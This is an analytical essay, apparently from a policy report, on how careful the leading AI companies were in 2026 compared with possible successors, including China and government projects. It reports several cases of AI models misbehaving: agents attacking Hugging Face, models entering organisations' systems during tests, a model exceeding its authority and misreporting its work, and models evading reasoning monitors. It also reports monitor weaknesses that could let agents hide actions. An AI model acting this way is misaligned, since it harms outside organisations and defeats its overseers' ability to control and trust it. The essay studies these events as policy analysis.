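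A conditional promise could also persuade competitors to be careful. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, when carelessness was very dangerous, the winning strategy was to start safe and then respond to what the opponent did. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but it takes effect only once Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If every company waits for that evidence before committing, none will go first. The Future of Life Institute found this pattern in the companies' support for a slowdown in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if many companies in several countries did so together, and none offered to move first.

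The companies have gone somewhat further since the summer, making new proposals rather than only promising less, though most of these proposals depend on other companies or on lawmakers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei has asked for laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework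 on the pace of development by January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Regulation may change what companies are willing to write down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's practices to this law and to the European Union's AI Act. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its published rules is more likely to keep them, but it also has a reason to make them easy to keep.

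### Ownership and staff

OpenAI has also changed the structure that was supposed to make it keep its promises. It began as a nonprofit. In 2019, it created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns, so that extraordinary profits from AGI would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors.

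Without the cap, investors gain more from winning a race, so they have more reason to oppose a delay. But after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a committee of the Foundation's board can also oversee the company's safety decisions. However, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board members when the new structure took effect, so the Foundation is a weaker check than an independent owner would be.

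Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and it was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It held back new models that month though no written promise required it to, so its conduct can be better than its policy as well as worse.

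OpenAI's best-known loss of safety staff came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received that share. This is a more direct failure than most framework revisions, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount and its delivery could be checked without any change to the rules.

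Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Moves like his may make OpenAI less careful without making today's leading companies much less careful as a group. The effect on risk depends on which company is ahead when AI becomes dangerous.

### Military use

The leaders have also dropped or loosened restrictions on military work. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014, so Google's reversal is a fairly clear case of a founding value that did not last.

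By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that this was a big change. The leaders now differ little from their possible successors on defence work.

Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract rather than let the military use its model without restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Yet when journalists asked Amodei whether the model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He said such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A company may have little control over how a government uses its model, even if its policy is stricter than its competitors'.

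A company can drop a ban on military work without taking a greater risk of losing control of AI. It could help an army plan supplies and still test its models thoroughly. But military customers may come to depend on a model and resist a pause, and a government that sees AI as a weapon has more reason to fear a rival's lead.

### If the leaders' standards keep falling

If the present leaders are becoming less careful, replacing them does less damage, but a delay also gives their own standards more time to fall. In the worked example, where nobody's standards changed, a ten-year delay lowered expected care from 2.3 to 1.70. If the present leaders' score instead falls by 0.05 points a year and their successors' stays at 0.8, expected care ends at 1.40. The leaders' own decline accounts for 0.50 points of the loss and would happen even if they kept their lead. The possible change of leader accounts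 for another 0.40, compared with 0.60 in the original example.

Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks when their models approached dangerous thresholds, so the pressure on standards may come from capability and not, as the example assumes, from the passage of time. If AI progressed more slowly, the companies might keep their stricter promises for longer, and delay would do less harm than the example suggests.

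A decline in caution among the leaders also does not make other companies more careful. If Amodei is right that good practices spread from the leading company to the others, bad ones may spread the same way. Zvi raised this worry about Anthropic's revision, asking why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The companies that might succeed today's leaders also have a poor record on written promises. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments alongside those leaders, and every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Neither company had published one when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

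## What companies did in 2026 when caution was costly

In 2026 the leading companies repeatedly had to choose between caution and speed, so we can judge them by what they gave up as well as what they promised. During tests, several of their models broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training, held back some models and disclosed some of their failures. They also kept releasing more capable models all year.

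The table lists the main cases. *Reinforcement learning* is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Pre-training* is an earlier stage, and the most expensive one, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

| Company | Event | What it stopped | For how long | Likely cost | Who disclosed it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
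| Anthropic | Its Mythos model turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Anthropic, in April |
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Delayed research and extra computing | Hugging Face reported the attack first; OpenAI took responsibility eight days after it ended |
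| OpenAI | It could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | About four weeks | A later release, with restrictions | OpenAI, within a day |
| Anthropic | Its models entered three organisations' systems during tests | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training | Delayed training and staff time | Anthropic, three to four months after the first incident; it disclosed the pauses a month later |
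| OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Delayed training | OpenAI, within a week |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority in tests | Release | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later | A product planned for October | OpenAI's safety chief, to the Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic | It decided to raise its safety standards | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | A later next model | Anthropic, in its October share prospectus and a November essay |
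| Meta | It had safety and security concerns about a Muse model | Release | Unclear | Unclear | Zuckerberg, in September |
| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies during a test | No pause known | Unclear | Unclear | The press, before Google confirmed it |

### Pauses after the incidents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reported the July attack before anyone knew who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible, and it said so the next day. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the company then stopped many jobs involving Astra, which were still on hold on 18 August, waiting for stricter security.

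OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how much money or time it had lost. The only burden it quantified was its new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training in which models used tools.

OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days, from September to 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. It had cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out, which exposed flaws that it then fixed, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had described further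 weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic revealed its own pauses on 31 August, after most of the paused training had resumed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists some high-risk training environments that were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring system. Anthropic later let outside cyber evaluations resume under new rules for the testers. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

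That admission could hurt sales, and a company that cared only about its image would probably not have volunteered it. Google's record is less reassuring because the press reported the Gemini incident before Google confirmed it, so we can't tell whether Google would have disclosed it otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had incidents that they kept quiet or never noticed.

### How much ground the companies gave up

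By a rough estimate from Epoch's scores, a company that stopped completely while its rivals kept improving at the top score's usual rate would fall behind by about 0.4 points in 11 days, 0.5 in two weeks and 1.6 in six weeks. Based on the September scores, a six-week halt could erase Anthropic's 0.8-point lead over OpenAI but would erase less than a third of its 5.2-point lead over Moonshot.

These figures undermine the common defence of racing that pausing lets a less careful outsider take the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic can each pause for a few weeks without that happening, because the company most likely to benefit is the other one. This would not hold for many such pauses in a row.

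Anthropic's handling of Mythos was a bigger sacrifice. Four months of progress at the usual rate is almost 5 points, nearly the whole gap to Moonshot. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. But Anthropic held back only the general release, and its partners were using Mythos by April. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity but could still use the model in its own work.

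Starting in April, Anthropic also assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let this work displace other work, including research, where necessary, according to Gizmodo. By November, dozens more had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security teams, and over 100 others were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These transfers may be better evidence of commitment than the pauses, because the company gives up more work when an engineer moves for a year than when one waits for two weeks.

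### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on such a system given only a general goal.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and slowed Astra's development. It also told the government that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but said its safeguards were good enough for release.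 The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the public announcement.

OpenAI based its decision partly on its own tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of their requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models a very hard task to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

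OpenAI also restricted Astra in ways that could frustrate customers. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI warned other customers that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company interested only in revenue would have had good reason to release a less restricted product.

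However, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were sufficient, and it had a lot of money at stake. On 28 August, four days before it announced Astra's Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that by late October OpenAI was selling a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus and Pro subscribers and charging developers half the price of its predecessor. This wasn't necessarily reckless, since Terra kept Astra's protections. Still, only eight weeks passed between OpenAI announcing its first Critical model and selling a cheap one for routine office work.

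GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authority and in reporting its work to users, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The company gave up an October launch, just before its developer conference, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By OpenAI's own account, the new model is more likely than the original Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work and, in some tests, better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with admitting such problems but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. GPT-6.2 may well be better than the scrapped version, but OpenAI released it without fully solving a problem it had treated as serious enough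 to stop a launch.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, though no accident had forced it to choose. It lost its Pentagon contract as a result, and the Pentagon also banned the company.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic would handle catastrophic risk, because a company could refuse to support domestic surveillance and still rush to develop a dangerous model. The ban also doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

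The dispute also matters for longer timelines because a government that punishes a company for its restrictions and buys from more compliant competitors gives those competitors an advantage. One contract won't decide who leads in AI, but if governments become much bigger customers over ten or twenty years, this kind of pressure could select for leaders with fewer scruples.

### Calls to slow down

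In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition for an international framework, followed in July. Its signatories included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to write it, according to Axios. Supporting such a petition is unusual for a company, but OpenAI gave up very little by doing so, because the petition contained no request for any company to slow down alone.

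Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but also thought Anthropic was trying its best.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

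Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay in November went further than these calls because it didn't depend on anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that he said the delay might last longer. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to research how to make its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

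Tech Trenches objected that outsiders could not check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches reasonably concluded that something probably did move, because a company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic still released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

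Investors apparently weren't worried about the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. They rose about 7%, according to Tech Trenches, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. If investors do reward caution, a pause is weaker evidence that a company will sacrifice profit for safety. But possible successors that care only about profit would then also have a reason to be careful.

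### Whether the companies kept their promises on outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside a company, where they could follow a model's training and talk to staff instead of testing only the finished product.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Six METR employees can discuss almost anything with Anthropic's staff except user data, legal matters and the design of its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but it can't stop METR from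 publishing.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator is less convincing. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. An evaluator with so much other business to lose may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

OpenAI has kept a weaker version of its promise. On 16 November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

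The evaluators can see a good deal, but less than an employee can. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them has access to OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

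Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell the public what it couldn't check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

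In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whichever account of the firings is right.

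### Real sacrifices or ordinary damage control

On a favourable reading of this record, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up research time, engineers, launches and, in Anthropic's case, a government customer, mostly without a law forcing them to. They also disclosed embarrassing failures, some of which outsiders might never have discovered.

The unfavourable reading is that the companies did the least they could after a series of alarming failures. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet, but if they are even partly right, OpenAI's pauses repaired damage that a more careful company would have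 avoided.

Almost any company would stop some work after its software had broken into someone else's computers. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses all followed such break-ins, so they are weak evidence of whether these companies are unusually careful. The decisions that no incident forced are better evidence, including Anthropic's handling of Mythos and its November delay, and OpenAI's decisions to slow Astra and scrap GPT-6.1.

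Even among these cases, holding back a release is different from stopping development. It protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but doesn't protect anyone if the model escapes control inside the company. It may even make the race more dangerous if the company uses the unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic's November delay is the only case in the table in which a company postponed training a more powerful model without an incident or alarming test result prompting it, and it is also one of the hardest to verify.

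The favourable reading seems somewhat more accurate for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Both companies showed that they would accept delays of weeks or a few months, but neither has shown that it would stop for a year or let the other take a lasting lead, as the worst dangers might require.

### Companies that have had fewer chances to pause

xAI and the leading Chinese developers have no publicly known pauses or delays like these. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but there is no public sign that xAI slowed down in response. For Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the record is silent on whether their models have had similar accidents, as well as on what they did about them.

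This silence is weak evidence of carelessness. A company can't decide whether to pause over a serious break-in until it has built a model capable of one and noticed the problem. Outsiders then have to hear about its decision.

Suppose that in 2026 a leader had five occasions to pause and a follower had one, and that each had a 60% chance of pausing on any occasion. The leader would have had a 99% chance of pausing at least once. If the public hears about half of the follower's pauses, there is a 70% chance that it would have heard of none. For a careless follower with only a 10% chance of pausing, this rises to 95%. The public is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to hear of no pauses from a careless follower as from one as careful as the leader. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any company that had few occasions to pause and disclosed little about them.

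Meta is a partial exception. It delayed a model even though it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence that a possible future leader can also be careful, although we don't know how much the delay hurt Meta. Google, a current leader, had an incident that it was not the first to disclose.

The followers may soon face a harder choice. The Decoder reported that open-weight models had roughly matched the cyber abilities that the best closed models had four months earlier. If that lag holds, developers of open models could reach Astra's level around the start of 2027. They could not do as OpenAI did and release the model while reserving its most dangerous abilities for approved testers, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. They would have to keep the model closed, try to remove those abilities before publishing it, or publish it anyway and accept the risk.

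## China and government-run projects as possible leaders

Most of the possible successors discussed so far answer to shareholders. Over ten or twenty years, the lead could also pass to a Chinese company under state direction, a Chinese state project or a US government project. Different people would decide on safety in each case, under different pressures, though people who fear a change of leaders often lump the three together.

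| Possible leader | How it could take the lead | Who would decide on safety | What would favour caution | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company | It catches up as Chinese chips improve, or finds a better method | Its executives, within limits that regulators set | Regulators can block a release | Competition and a shortage of chips |
| A Chinese state project | The state pools the country's chips and researchers | Communist Party leaders | They have a lot to lose from a system they can't control | Military rivalry, and officials who hide bad news |
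| A US government project | Washington takes over or merges today's leading companies | The president and his appointees | Better security, no shareholders and no domestic rivals | The wish to beat China, and secrecy |

### Chinese companies

The best Chinese models were four to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, and a shortage of advanced chips is probably their developers' biggest constraint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. He said they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and thought China was "probably many years behind". On 16 November, the US also tightened its limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent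 computing power.

Bessent has an interest in saying that American policy works. But if he is right, a delay would help Chinese companies more than most other successors. Being many years behind in chips is a severe handicap if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, but a much smaller one if it arrives in 2045. Forethought's estimates of who would lead also shift towards China over a similar period.

A Chinese company's executives decide how to train a model, but they need the state's approval to offer it to the public. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

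Most of those risks concern what a chatbot says, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The drafters also advised companies to be wary of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but they included no test for these abilities. The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore use a dangerous model for its own research without asking for permission.

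Even so, the Chinese regulator can require approval before a model is released, which no American agency can do. In Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If Beijing wanted companies to test for hacking ability or loss of control before a release, it could probably add these tests to its existing approval process.

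For now, Chinese policy on catastrophic risks is mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a government-linked industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and study the risks of advanced systems, but they did not name a level of danger at which they would stop.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, went further in July 2025 by publishing a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested a range of recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line. The framework closely resembles those of the American companies in form. But the laboratory isn't one of China's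 leading developers, and none of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had a comparable framework of its own by June 2026.

China also has a growing number of researchers who work on these problems. By Concordia AI's count, China's output of frontier AI safety papers roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has joined Western scientists in calling for international red lines on AI that copies itself or deceives its developers. A careful Chinese leader would therefore have people to consult, though it is hard to tell from outside whether executives at DeepSeek or Moonshot do so.

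### Whether Chinese developers care less

The evidence that Chinese companies are less safety-conscious than today's leaders is their low safety grades, missing safety frameworks and lack of any publicly known pause. The chip shortage may further weaken their safety efforts, because a company with few chips gives up more of its research when it uses some of them for safety tests. However, Chinese companies' grades may be low partly because they don't disclose their precautions.

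What Chinese companies want may not matter much, because the government would probably take a close interest in any company that came close to leading the world in AI. It would then matter more whether the Communist Party cares about losing control of AI.

China's officials say that it takes AI safety seriously. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. A government-backed standards committee listed loss of control among the dangers of AI in its 2025 governance framework. In November 2026, Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

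The Party has an unusually strong reason to mean this. It has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can challenge its rule, and an AI system that nobody could control might do that. But governments, like companies, can make statements without giving anything up. China also trails the United States, and whoever is behind in a race gains if everyone slows down. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if China gave something up while it was ahead.

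The Chinese government has done something like this in another industry. Within a week of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, it suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations, and it did not resume them until October 2012, although China was building more reactors than any other country. So the government can hold back a strategic industry for a year and a half over a danger it has only seen elsewhere. However, it had less reason to hurry than it might with AI, because no country could dominate the world by finishing a power station first.

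On balance, Chinese developers' low safety grades today are poor evidence of how a leading Chinese AI developer would behave in 2040, because the government could make every Chinese developer more careful within months, or tell them all to hurry.

### A Chinese state project

Chinese developers compete with one another for scarce chips. The government could order them to hand over those chips, and their best researchers, to a single team. There is no public sign that it has done so. But Kalash argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments in China, the United States and several other countries are already gaining control of AI through share purchases, subsidies, procurement and access to computing power. China could create a state project through such steps without announcing one.

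The Party's top leaders would decide how much risk to accept. They could stop the whole project with one order, without opposition from shareholders or domestic competitors. But they might not learn of a danger in time to do so. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned over safety and criticised their employers publicly. A researcher who did this in a secret Chinese programme would risk prison, and a manager who had promised results would have good reason to hide a failure.

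The armed forces would probably push for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI that makes decisions faster than its enemies can. Liao also worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

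Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans should always take part in major military decisions. VOA noted that neither government put this in a written statement. In November 2024, both governments had published Xi's agreement with Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a written rule about military operations would not cover the danger that a model escapes its developers' control during training.

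An agreement from September 2026 addresses that problem more directly. The two countries are setting up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, though officials had not settled the details as of November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The channel could help a great deal if an AI system escaped, but only if the government responsible was willing to admit the escape to its main rival.

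### How the US government could take over

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as examples of how nuclear analogies have shaped American policy.

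The government would probably build on existing work. It could take over or merge the leading companies, in which case the same researchers might go on training the same models, but different people would have the authority to stop them.

Several proposals for public ownership would not give the government that authority. Trump said "I might" when TIME asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The arrangement would follow the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a stake of 5%. A shareholder with a small stake and no board seat could profit from an AI model but could not delay its release.

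Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes a much larger proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares. His main reason is to share the wealth. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the companies outright because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands.

Kalash prefers small government stakes with limited voting rights. He warns of a conflict of interest if a government becomes a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. The conflict matters for safety because a government that earned money from a model and used it in its army would have two reasons not to withdraw it.

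A government can also pressure a company it doesn't own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has threatened AI companies with export controls if they don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Pentagon leaders also reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, as leverage to make Nvidia reinstate its chief executive. A Pentagon official denied this to the Washington Post, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. A government willing to use the law this way could also tell a company to train faster or to stop, though nobody proposed using it to make AI safer.

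R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both outright government ownership and partial stakes. It argues mainly that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that innovation would suffer. Slower innovation is not obviously bad to someone who mainly fears catastrophe, but the objection also matters for safety, since officials who bet on one technical approach might neglect a safer one.

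Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to restrain the companies without owning them. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took more than six times that many. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

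### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far chosen to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

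Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. A company can therefore choose an auditor whose methods suit it.

When the administration and the signatories met again on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor.

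The accord's list of signatories may be its most useful feature for the argument about longer timelines. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the signatories are Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI now creates one and pays an outsider to check its work, one of the least careful possible successors will have improved. The present leaders already had safety teams, so they have less to change under the accord. The accord does nothing to change DeepSeek or Mistral.

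On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The other leaders are Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will also recommend better ways to report and respond to incidents under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

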